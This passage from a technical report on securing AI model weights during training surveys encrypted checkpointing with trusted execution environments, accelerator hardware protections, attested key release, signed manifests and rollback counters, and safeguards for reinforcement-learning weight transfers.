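Attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is safe. If a company approves a trainer that includes a malicious package, the TEE will protect that package along with the rest of the trainer. The measurement may also cover only what the TEE loads at launch, so a Python package that a script installs later might not appear in the report.

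### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host. Data should arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator should decrypt it. The accelerator must cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting, and it must finish encrypting before it restores that access. To save a checkpoint, the accelerator would likewise have to encrypt the weights before the host could read them.

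The draft adds several hardware requirements. The table shows how each would protect a save or restore.

| Requirement | Attack on a checkpoint that it should stop |
|---|---|
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls and the host can't override | Copying plaintext weights out of accelerator memory |
| Keys in a secure element that the host can't access | Taking the key from a compromised host and decrypting stored checkpoints |
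| Accelerators that authenticate each other without relying on the host | Posing as an accelerator to receive weights |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Tapping the links as shards move between chips |
| Signature checks on all accelerator code, down to individual operations | Loading a program that writes out weights unencrypted |
| Tamper protection for the compute cores and memory | Physically probing the chip where weights are in plaintext |

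Even with signature checks, an attacker can leak data by combining approved operations. For example, training needs both matrix multiplication and memory copying, but a compromised host could use the copy operation to move the weights into a buffer it is allowed to read. The draft calls this a composition attack and suggests two defenses. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or the company could allow only large, combined operations that it has verified can't leak data.

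Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether the two defenses are feasible for training. They are also unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and new hardware security features take years to develop.

### Graphcore's encrypted checkpoints

The most complete published protocol for encrypting checkpoints on an accelerator comes from Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore. Vaswani and colleagues built experimental features called IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX) into the GC200, one of Graphcore's accelerators. The GC200 has 1,472 small processors, called tiles, with about 900 MB of memory between them on the chip itself. ITX adds three main parts:

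- A security chip on the same board creates the device's identity, signs attestation reports and manages keys.
- A trusted mode stops the host from reading tile memory or changing the accelerator's settings. Only a reset ends this mode, and the reset also erases the keys and tile memory.
- Encryption engines, between the tiles and the host, run AES-256-GCM at the full speed of the connection.

The features on the accelerator take up less than 1% of its area.

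This design needs little from the host during training because Graphcore's compiler plans the whole run in advance, including which tile holds which weights and when data moves. The developer compiles the training script on a separate trusted machine, encrypts the resulting program and uploads it to the server. The security chip then issues an attestation report that identifies the job, and the developer checks the report before releasing the keys. Python code on the server never receives plaintext weights.

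A malicious package on the compiling machine could still produce a program that sends weights through the region ITX leaves unencrypted for public data. But the compiled program doesn't change during the run, so the company can inspect it beforehand. For groups that don't trust one another, Vaswani and colleagues suggest that each member compile the script and confirm that the results match. A company could do the same with two independently maintained machines.

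#### Saving a checkpoint

The compiler turns each checkpoint into an encrypted stream. Each tile divides its part into frames of up to 1 KB, which include a 16-byte nonce and a 16-byte authentication tag. The nonce identifies the frame's exact place:

| Field in the nonce | Substitution that it exposes |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint type | A frame from another kind of stream, such as training data |
| Epoch | A frame from before or after a different restart |
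| Checkpoint number | A frame from another save in the same epoch |
| Chip and tile | A frame that another part of the hardware wrote |
| Frame number | A frame out of order |

The epoch number here goes up each time the job resumes, not after each pass through the training data as is usual. Each epoch has its own checkpoint key.

Using a new write key each time a job resumes avoids the repeated nonces that a rollback can cause. Suppose a job fails during epoch 1 and resumes from checkpoint 7. The security chip loads the epoch 1 key for reading and a new epoch 2 key for writing. If the job then saves a second checkpoint 8 with different weights, it uses a different key and different nonces from the first.

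Small frames add more data than the 2 MiB chunks in the earlier software example. The running example's 980 GB checkpoint would need about 988 million frames, whose nonces and tags would add 32 GB, compared with 13 MB for the chunks. But the ITX engines can encrypt outgoing data at 32 GB per second, so a 15.3 GB shard would take about half a second.

#### Restoring it

A restore reverses the process:

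1. The security chip gives each tile the epoch and checkpoint number to load.
2. The tile works out which nonce its next frame should have and requests that frame from host memory.
3. An encryption engine checks the frame's tag and decrypts it.
4. The tile compares the frame's nonce with the one it expected. If they differ, it reports a security error, and the security chip can stop the job and erase the tiles' memory.

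The tag check alone wouldn't detect a genuine frame in the wrong place. Each tile reads back its own part of the checkpoint, so the protocol suits a restart on the same layout. Resharding would need extra trusted code to match old frames to new tiles.

#### Tests on small models

Vaswani and colleagues trained three sizes of ResNet, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images. They used one GC200 at reduced speed. ITX increased training time by 3% for the largest model, ResNet-110 (from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds), and by 58% for the smallest, ResNet-20.

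Nearly all the extra time went to programming the encryption engines, which the researchers attribute to unfinished firmware. Encrypting the data caused only 1.3% of the overhead. The researchers expect setup costs to be negligible in a run that lasts weeks, which seems reasonable. But ResNet-110 has only about 1.7 million weights, roughly 40,000 times fewer than the 70-billion-parameter example. The tests show that the engines work during training but provide little evidence about saving hundreds of gigabytes from many chips at once.

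#### What the prototype left out

The prototype ran on a single accelerator, but the running example's full training state would fill the memory of about 1,090 of them. The links between chips are unencrypted, so an attacker with physical access could read or change the data they carry. Such an attacker could also capture keys as they travel across the board from the security chip to the accelerator. Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the security functions onto the accelerator and encrypting the links in a later generation.

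Secure resumption was not implemented either, so the restore protocol above is untested. Even if it works as planned, the host could request an old checkpoint and supply the matching frames, and every check would pass. Preventing this requires trusted storage that records which checkpoint is the latest.

### Plinius and training inside a CPU enclave

An earlier system, *Plinius* (Yuhala, Felber and colleagues, 2021), avoided moving weights between an accelerator and its host by training entirely on a CPU. It runs a small machine-learning library inside an SGX enclave, which stores an encrypted copy of the model in persistent memory. This memory is nearly as fast as ordinary memory but keeps its contents when the power fails.

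During training, the enclave updates this copy directly, without writing a file. The persistent memory also holds a backup of the last consistent version, in case a crash interrupts an update. After a restart, the enclave decrypts the model and continues. Saving was 3.2 times as fast as with checkpoints on disk, and restoring was 3.7 times as fast.

The gains came from very small models. SGX enclaves at the time had only 93.5 MB of usable memory, enough for the training state of about 6.7 million parameters at 14 bytes each. Larger programs could swap data in and out of the enclave, but swapping slowed them down.

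Plinius also relies on the enclave's own code not to leak the weights. To limit that code, Yuhala and colleagues split the libraries into trusted and untrusted parts, which reduced the trusted code base by about 44%. Doing the same for PyTorch and CUDA would be a much bigger job.

### What NVIDIA's confidential computing protects

NVIDIA sells GPUs that extend a confidential VM to the accelerator. On its Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode encrypts commands and data sent between the CPU and GPU, and traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection within a server. Weights are in plaintext inside the GPU package, which is part of the trusted hardware.

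The confidential VM has to contain a full operating system because NVIDIA's GPU driver runs there. The driver checks the GPU's attestation and sets up the encrypted connection. In a standard training setup, PyTorch, the checkpoint code and all the packages that the trainer imports are also inside. A save then works as follows:

1. The GPU encrypts the shard and sends it to a buffer in host memory.
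2. Software in the confidential VM decrypts it.
3. PyTorch receives an ordinary plaintext copy and continues with staging, planning and writing.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the host and counted 17,505 calls to the CPU's decryption function, covering 8.44 GiB in total.

A malicious package in the trainer can therefore read the weights as easily as before. Confidential mode protects them from the hypervisor and the server's administrators, which software encryption in the trainer can't do. This suits the trusted worker described earlier. A company could run only the worker in the confidential VM and keep the controller, with all its research code, outside.

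The worker would still have to encrypt its checkpoints in software. Data on its way to a disk or network leaves the VM through memory that the host can read, so an unencrypted `.distcp` file would expose the weights again.

Blackwell also does not meet the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the GPU's memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

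#### Slower copies to the host

Staging is likely to take longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second between a GPU and its host, because one CPU core handles each GPU's encryption. Using more threads didn't help. At that speed, a 15.3 GB shard takes about 1.5 seconds to copy, though the eight GPUs in a server can each use a separate core.

Pinned memory, one of the main ways to speed up staging, gave no benefit on the tested system. Confidential mode also makes the program wait for copies that would otherwise run in the background. Moving these copies to a separate thread recovered most of the lost time in tests of model serving. It might also help checkpointing, but the tests didn't cover that.

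#### The cost of training on several GPUs

Estimates of the cost have differed enormously. Asad and Grunseid ran training on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and off:

| Model | Time per step, off | Time per step, on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
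| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole increase to encrypted communication between GPUs. At 13%, a 90-day run would take about 12 days longer.

A year earlier, Lee and colleagues had estimated that training on four GPUs would take 8.68 times as long on average. For GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the figure was 41.6. They studied data-parallel training, in which GPUs combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With $n$ GPUs and $k$ such exchanges per step, they count

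$$4k(n-1)$$

encryption and decryption operations. GPT-2-XL used 142 exchanges, so four GPUs needed 1,704 operations per step. Combining the exchanges into fewer, larger ones reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times. Fully sharded training did much better, with an increase of 21% on two GPUs.

The 2026 measurements are a better guide to current hardware. NVIDIA had not released the necessary drivers when Lee and colleagues did their study, so they emulated the encryption with their own GPU programs. They also trained GPT-2-XL on one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to offset the time spent on communication.

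However, Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they tested only one server, while the 70-billion-parameter example needs eight. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so traffic between servers must go through the CPUs and the slow encrypted path. They didn't measure this overhead, which could be much more than 13% for a job that communicates heavily between servers. A newer standard called TDISP could restore direct transfers, but both the GPU and the network card must support it.

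Researchers would also lose some tools, because confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling and makes the usual GPU timing functions unreliable. These restrictions are deliberate because precise timing and profiling data can leak secrets.

### What Ascend-CC changes

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, removed the CPU from the trusted code base by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. They needed no new hardware. A run goes as follows:

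1. The host copies the encrypted model and data to the accelerator.
2. The firmware removes the host's access to that memory and to the list of queued operations.
3. It checks that the operations and their order match the approved ones.
4. It decrypts the model and data in place, then runs the operations.
5. It encrypts the output and gives the host access to the result.

PyTorch still runs on the host, but it never receives the plaintext weights. A compromised host also can't add an operation that copies the weights into the output, because the check in step 3 would fail. This is why Thiergart and colleagues consider the design promising.

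The published overhead for inference is 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028% for one with 8 billion. During inference, the accelerator decrypts the weights once and then encrypts only a small output each time, whereas a training save would have to encrypt the rank's entire shard. Ascend-CC encrypts data on the accelerator's four general-purpose cores, which could become a bottleneck with 15 GB to process.

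Ascend-CC is designed to let the host copy out only the model's results, so checkpointing would also need a new, approved firmware operation that exports the weights and optimizer state in encrypted form. A company that buys accelerators can't easily add this operation itself, because the accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

### How experts rank this work

Experts consider this kind of protection important but hard to achieve. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) is a research agenda that draws on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof "secure weight module", dedicated hardware that would protect weights against theft and misuse, ranked eighth.

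Neither ranked in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that also reflects how difficult the work is and how much others are already doing. That ranking makes sense for accelerator features, which depend on a few chip companies and take years to arrive. A confidential VM around a trusted worker is more practical in the short term because the hardware is already on sale.

Gekker and colleagues also observe that current confidential computing projects focus mainly on inference, even though training pipelines handle equally sensitive assets, including checkpoints. A secure weight module built for inference could take in the weights once and never release them, while one built for training would have to export an encrypted copy every few minutes and load one back after each failure.

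## Who may decrypt a checkpoint and how a restore is checked

Encrypting a checkpoint doesn't protect the weights if an unauthorized job can decrypt it, so before each load a company has to decide whether the job should get the key. It also has to check that the files are the right ones, because an attacker may have replaced them with altered or outdated copies.

### The jobs that read weights

Most of the jobs that use weights after a save could do their work without exposing plaintext to research code.

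| Job | What it needs | Does research code need plaintext weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming a run | The full training state | No, if a trusted loader passes it to a trusted worker |
| Evaluation | The model's answers | No, it can call an inference service |
| Fine-tuning | Losses and weight updates | Usually not, but new optimizer or layer code does |
| Interpretability | The model's internal activity, and sometimes the weights | Often, with current tools |
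| Format conversion | Every tensor once | No, a small reviewed program can do it |
| Export to inference | The working weights, encrypted for the inference servers | No, for the same reason |
| Generating text for reinforcement learning | The newest working weights after each update | No, it only needs the text |

Evaluation is probably the most common of these, and it accounted for 57% of checkpoint resharding on ByteDance's platform. An evaluation job sends prompts and scores the answers, so it can use a service that holds the weights. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such service, which handles automated evaluations, internal use, customer traffic and reinforcement learning. A company that already runs such a service has little reason to give evaluation jobs a decryption key.

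Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, recommend the same approach for model development in general. Google DeepMind would build interfaces that support standard machine-learning work, then harden them, to limit how many people can access weights on their own.

Interpretability research is the hardest work to move behind an interface. Researchers study activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes, and often change them partway through a calculation to see the effect. Many work in interactive notebooks, which Thiergart and colleagues would ban from Weight Enclaves. Sending the activations out isn't practical either. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, the 16-bit activations for one token take up 1.3 MB, which takes about 10 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second.

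The analysis therefore has to run where the model runs. A reviewed library could record activations, replace them, or train small classifiers on them, and return only the results. As with new training code, researchers could develop their methods on small models first.

### Reinforcement learning moves weights constantly

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights. The attempts are usually generated on separate accelerators, called generators here, which need new weights after every update or every few updates. If the trainer sent out the 140 GB of working weights for a 70-billion-parameter model every two minutes, each copy of the model on the generators would receive about 100 TB a day.

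Older systems passed these weights through storage. *Laminar* (2025) estimates that this adds 10 to 20 seconds to each update, so its design keeps the weights in the host memory of the generators' servers. *RLBoost* (2025) sends them to cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. This is cheap, but it would put valuable weights on a changing set of rented machines.

The fastest systems write directly from one accelerator's memory to another's over the network. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu et al., 2025) describes how Perplexity updates a trillion-parameter model in about 1.3 seconds by sending the weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs. The sender needs only a memory address and an access key, and the receiving server runs no code to accept the data. An attacker with those addresses and keys could overwrite an inference GPU's model in the same way.

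#### WeightBridge

Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, present a newer library from Meta and Harvard. In one production workload they studied, GPUs spent up to 27% of the total running time waiting for weight transfers. WeightBridge reduces this delay in three steps:

1. It finds out which weights each accelerator holds. To do this, it numbers every element of a checkpoint, runs each worker's normal loading function on the numbers, and records where they end up.
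2. It plans a transfer in which the trainers together send only one copy of the model. The generators then exchange pieces until each has what it needs.
3. It reuses the plan for every update.

For a 30-billion-parameter model, this cut the transfer time from 3.57 seconds to 0.18. The library also worked with a model of just over a trillion parameters on 64 servers.

Direct transfers, which avoid host memory, were faster as well as safer. GPUs waited an average of 0.14 seconds per update with direct transfers, and 0.61 seconds when both sides staged the weights in host memory so that other work could continue. However, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card. At the 10 GB per second measured in that mode, each generator GPU would take about 0.8 seconds just to load its 7.6 GB share of this model.

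A coding agent produced the 0.18-second result. Claude Opus 5, given the library and a general guide, added WeightBridge to an existing training framework in about 25 minutes of working time. Jiang and colleagues also used an agent to add it to an internal framework at Meta. AI-written code therefore already helps transfer every weight, and a company should review it as carefully as the code that saves checkpoints.

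These transfers bypass checkpoint storage, so rules about decryption keys don't cover them. The transfer plan is a good place to add a check, because both fabric-lib and WeightBridge work out in advance what each accelerator sends and where. A trusted program could compare this plan with a list of attested generators and reject any other destination. Without such a check, research code that controls the plan might be able to add a machine that isn't on the list.

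#### Smaller updates and bandwidth caps

Reinforcement learning often makes changes too small to alter a weight stored in BF16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) therefore sends only the working weights that changed, with no loss of accuracy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports updates up to about 100 times smaller after compression, and *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a 79-fold reduction for an 8-billion-parameter model.

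Even so, the generators have to be inside the Weight Enclave. An update one-hundredth the size of the 140 GB working weights is 1.4 GB, and sending one every two minutes takes 93 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief could copy out the full working weights in three hours and 20 minutes.

Sparse updates also help a thief who already has an old copy of the weights, because the thief can bring it up to date with much less data. A company should consider this when it sets a bandwidth cap, especially if it started from a public model.

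Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest spreading reinforcement learning across enclaves by carrying gradients between them on physical media once a day. This would require training methods that still work when generators use day-old weights.

### What INTELLECT-2's checksum proves

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model with generators run by volunteers around the world. The team had to make sure that the volunteers' machines used the correct weights, but it didn't need to keep those weights secret because it released the finished model publicly.

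The trainer splits each new checkpoint into shards and sends them to relay servers, which keep the last five versions. Generators can start downloading before the relay has the whole checkpoint. When a generator has all the shards, it joins them and computes a SHA-256 checksum, a 32-byte value that would almost certainly change if any part of the file did. If the result differs from the trainer's checksum, the generator discards the checkpoint and tries the next one, because a second download would probably finish too late to be useful.

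A matching checksum shows that the generator has the same bytes the trainer hashed, provided the checksum is the one the trainer computed. In INTELLECT-2, the relay servers supply both the shards and the checksum. Jaghouar and colleagues treat these servers as trusted, but an attacker who controlled one could replace both undetected unless generators authenticated the checksum another way.

A checksum also can't show that a generator used the weights it downloaded. INTELLECT-2 tests this separately with TOPLOC. Each generator submits a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, and a trusted machine checks it by running the same text through the correct model. The test slowed generation by about 1%, and checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating. A company could use a similar test on its own generators, since a tampered one could feed harmful examples back into training.

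### Releasing a key for one checkpoint

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a key service can release a model's key only to approved code. The paper covers inference, but the method also suits checkpoints if the service checks each job's purpose as well. A restore would then go as follows:

1. The company's job scheduler signs a record of the job's purpose, program and checkpoint. The job can't be allowed to state its own purpose, because hostile code would simply lie.
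2. The loader starts in a trusted execution environment. It creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report.
3. The loader sends the key service this report, the job record and the checkpoint's wrapped data key.
4. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the code is on its approved list, and looks up whether this purpose allows access to this checkpoint.
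5. If the request is an exception, the service waits for a second person to approve it.
6. The service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the loader's temporary public key and logs the release.

A thief who intercepts the reply can't use it, because only the loader has the matching private key. AWS's key service works this way when a request includes a signed attestation document. An example policy from AWS requires both a particular role and particular measurements of the machine's software. AWS (2025) extended this from its special enclaves to ordinary cloud servers. A company would still have to add rules for each purpose, such as these:

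| Purpose | Checkpoints it can open | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic restart | The run's latest good checkpoint | Automatic |
| Rollback after a loss spike | One earlier checkpoint from the same run | Second person |
| Evaluation through the inference service | Those the run has marked for evaluation | Automatic |
| Export to inference | The chosen final checkpoint | Second person |
| Debugging | One checkpoint, for a few hours | Second person |

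For the exceptions, Thiergart and colleagues want two people, at least one of them with the highest internal clearance, to authorize operations on protected weights or their keys. They recommend enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a secret between the two.

#### Where to put the key service

The easiest way to control decryption is to use a cloud provider's key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the key's access policy can effectively decrypt the model. An attacker who takes over the company's administrator account could therefore grant themselves access, so policy changes should also require two people.

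Running the key service on the company's own machine removes the cloud provider's control over it, but the company then has to protect the keys and verify attestation reports correctly, both of which are difficult. A third option is to run the key service inside a trusted execution environment, which RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 effectively require. Some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the service might have to run continuously and keep its keys in memory, where a power failure could destroy them.

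A company should also remove old loaders from the approved list when it finds flaws in them. Otherwise, an attacker can start a flawed version and exploit it to get keys. The service should refuse any loader running in debug mode, because a debugger can read its memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when someone needs to decrypt the weights. That won't work for an active run, which could fail at any moment and need a checkpoint to resume. A company could instead keep the active run's keys online and those for older checkpoints offline.

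### Signed manifests

A key service controls who can read a checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint is complete or who wrote it. A signed manifest that lists every shard's hash, along with the run, training step and layout, can show both.

A hash of the whole checkpoint would detect any change but wouldn't show where it was, as *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) points out. That paper hashes each tensor in a safetensors file separately and combines the results in a Merkle tree. In such a tree, each parent hash comes from the two below it:

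$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256 and $\|$ joins two values. The hash at the top, called the root, depends on every piece of data, so signing it protects the whole checkpoint. A loader can still verify one piece without reading the others.

If the 980 GB checkpoint has 467,300 chunks, its hash tree has 19 levels above the chunks. A loader can check any chunk with 19 hashes, or 608 bytes. This suits resharding, where a rank may need only a few chunks from many old shards.

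The secure writers described earlier should create the manifest, because a malicious trainer with the signing key could approve forged checkpoints. After a save, each writer reports its hashes and step number to one coordinating writer. The coordinating writer signs the manifest only if it has a report for every rank and all the step numbers match. The loader checks the signature before anything else and stops if the check fails. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) recommends a similar rule for training data, that the trainer verify the root before loading anything.

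Requiring all shards to have the same step number prevents the loader from combining shards from different saves, whether an attack or a crash during a save caused the mix. But the trainer supplies the step numbers, so a malicious trainer could still label old or altered weights with the current number.

*SciCheck* (2026) offers a way to detect this by repeating some of the training. For each short segment of training, the trainer records the starting state, the data used and the weights at the end, and commits to these records with a Merkle tree. A verifier then reruns randomly chosen segments and measures how close the results are to the recorded weights. A verifier that checks 1% of the segments has only a 1% chance of picking any particular one, so the method is much better at catching widespread tampering than a single well-chosen change.

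### Rollback to an old checkpoint

A signed manifest stays valid forever, so an attacker who can write to storage could replace the latest checkpoint with a complete older one, whose signature and hashes would still pass verification. Doing this at every restart could stall a run, and restoring a checkpoint from before safety training could undo that training without anyone noticing.

The loader needs a trusted record of the latest checkpoint, stored somewhere that the attacker can't change. A simple version is a counter that only goes up:

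1. The coordinating writer reads the current count, $n$, and puts $n+1$ in the new manifest.
2. It waits until storage has confirmed every shard and the manifest.
3. It raises the counter to $n+1$ and stores the manifest's hash beside it.
4. At the next restart, the loader accepts only the manifest whose hash matches the one stored beside the counter.

If the writer crashes before step 3, the loader uses checkpoint $n$ and the run loses one save. If the writer instead raised the counter first and then crashed, no complete checkpoint would match it and the run couldn't restart.

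Engineers sometimes need to roll back on purpose. With a second person's approval, they can raise the counter to $n+1$ and set its stored hash to that of an older manifest. The old checkpoint then becomes the latest valid one, and the counter still never decreases.

The counter must survive failures without rolling back. Restoring its server from last week's backup would also restore last week's count. Keeping the counter on several machines and requiring most of them to agree on its value would reduce this risk.

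| Problem | Checksum stored beside the files | Signed manifest | Signed manifest and counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| An attacker replaces a shard and its checksum | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| An attacker restores a complete older checkpoint | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A malicious trainer saves altered weights | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Lost keys and emergency access

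These protections can also destroy a run. If a company loses the only key that unwraps its data keys, every checkpoint that depends on that key becomes useless. The run would continue until its next failure, probably a few hours later on a large cluster, and staff who noticed the loss before then could save again under a new key. It is therefore worth having a trusted loader test-decrypt a few chunks of each new checkpoint while the weights are still in accelerator memory.

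An outage of the key service is less damaging but still expensive. At the roughly $11 per GPU-hour implied by *Checkmate*'s estimate, 16,000 idle accelerators cost about $176,000 an hour. A routine software update could cause an outage by changing the loader's measurements, which would make the key service reject every restart. The company should approve the new measurements before it installs the update.

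Emergency access is the usual remedy for a key service outage, but it can recreate the problem the service was meant to solve. If one administrator can retrieve every key, an attacker only has to compromise that administrator or fake an emergency. Splitting a backup key among several people with secret sharing protects against both loss of the key and a single dishonest employee.

Emergency procedures should also differ from normal ones as little as possible. Staff might manually approve a restart for one checkpoint and a limited time, but the key should still go only to an approved loader, because restarting a training run doesn't require anyone to see the plaintext key.

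### Crash dumps and debugging copies

When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to a file, called a crash dump, so that engineers can find the cause. If a trainer or loader crashes during a restore, the dump could contain plaintext weights, data keys or both. A server in the running example can hold about 122 GB of training state in host memory. Some monitoring systems automatically upload dumps to storage that many engineers can read. Virtual machine snapshots can cause the same problem.

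A company should turn off full memory dumps for any process that handles weights. Short error reports with no tensor values are enough to diagnose many failures. If engineers need a full dump, the server can encrypt it with a public key, and the company can handle it under the same approval rules as a checkpoint.

People also make plaintext copies on purpose. An engineer fixing a failed conversion might save one and forget to delete it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat an inference system's protection. They recommend either destroying the unencrypted weights after preparing a model for inference or doing the training and preparation inside a trusted execution environment from the start.

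### Researcher access and speed

Researchers have good reasons to want direct access. Some bugs appear only at full scale, and inspecting the weights may be the quickest way to understand a strange result. A 30-minute wait for approval could waste $88,000 of accelerator time. Restrictions could also slow down safety work, because interpretability researchers often don't know in advance which operations they will need. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether their strictest controls on accelerator code are feasible for this kind of research.

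Slow approvals can reduce security too. If getting a key takes a day, people will keep their own copies of checkpoints or ask for broader permissions than they need.

But few jobs require direct access. Evaluations and new training stages, which caused most of the resharding at ByteDance, can mostly run through fixed services. A company can approve these jobs automatically and have staff available at all hours to handle the rest. It should track how long exceptions take and which ones recur. If researchers keep requesting plaintext for the same kind of experiment, the company should add it to the reviewed service.

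Restrictions should also depend on what a model can do. Small experimental models can stay open to everyone on the research team, so people can test ideas quickly. The strict rules make sense for models whose theft would do serious harm, and a company should have them working before it trains such a model. Otherwise, the early checkpoints will already be in places the key service doesn't control.
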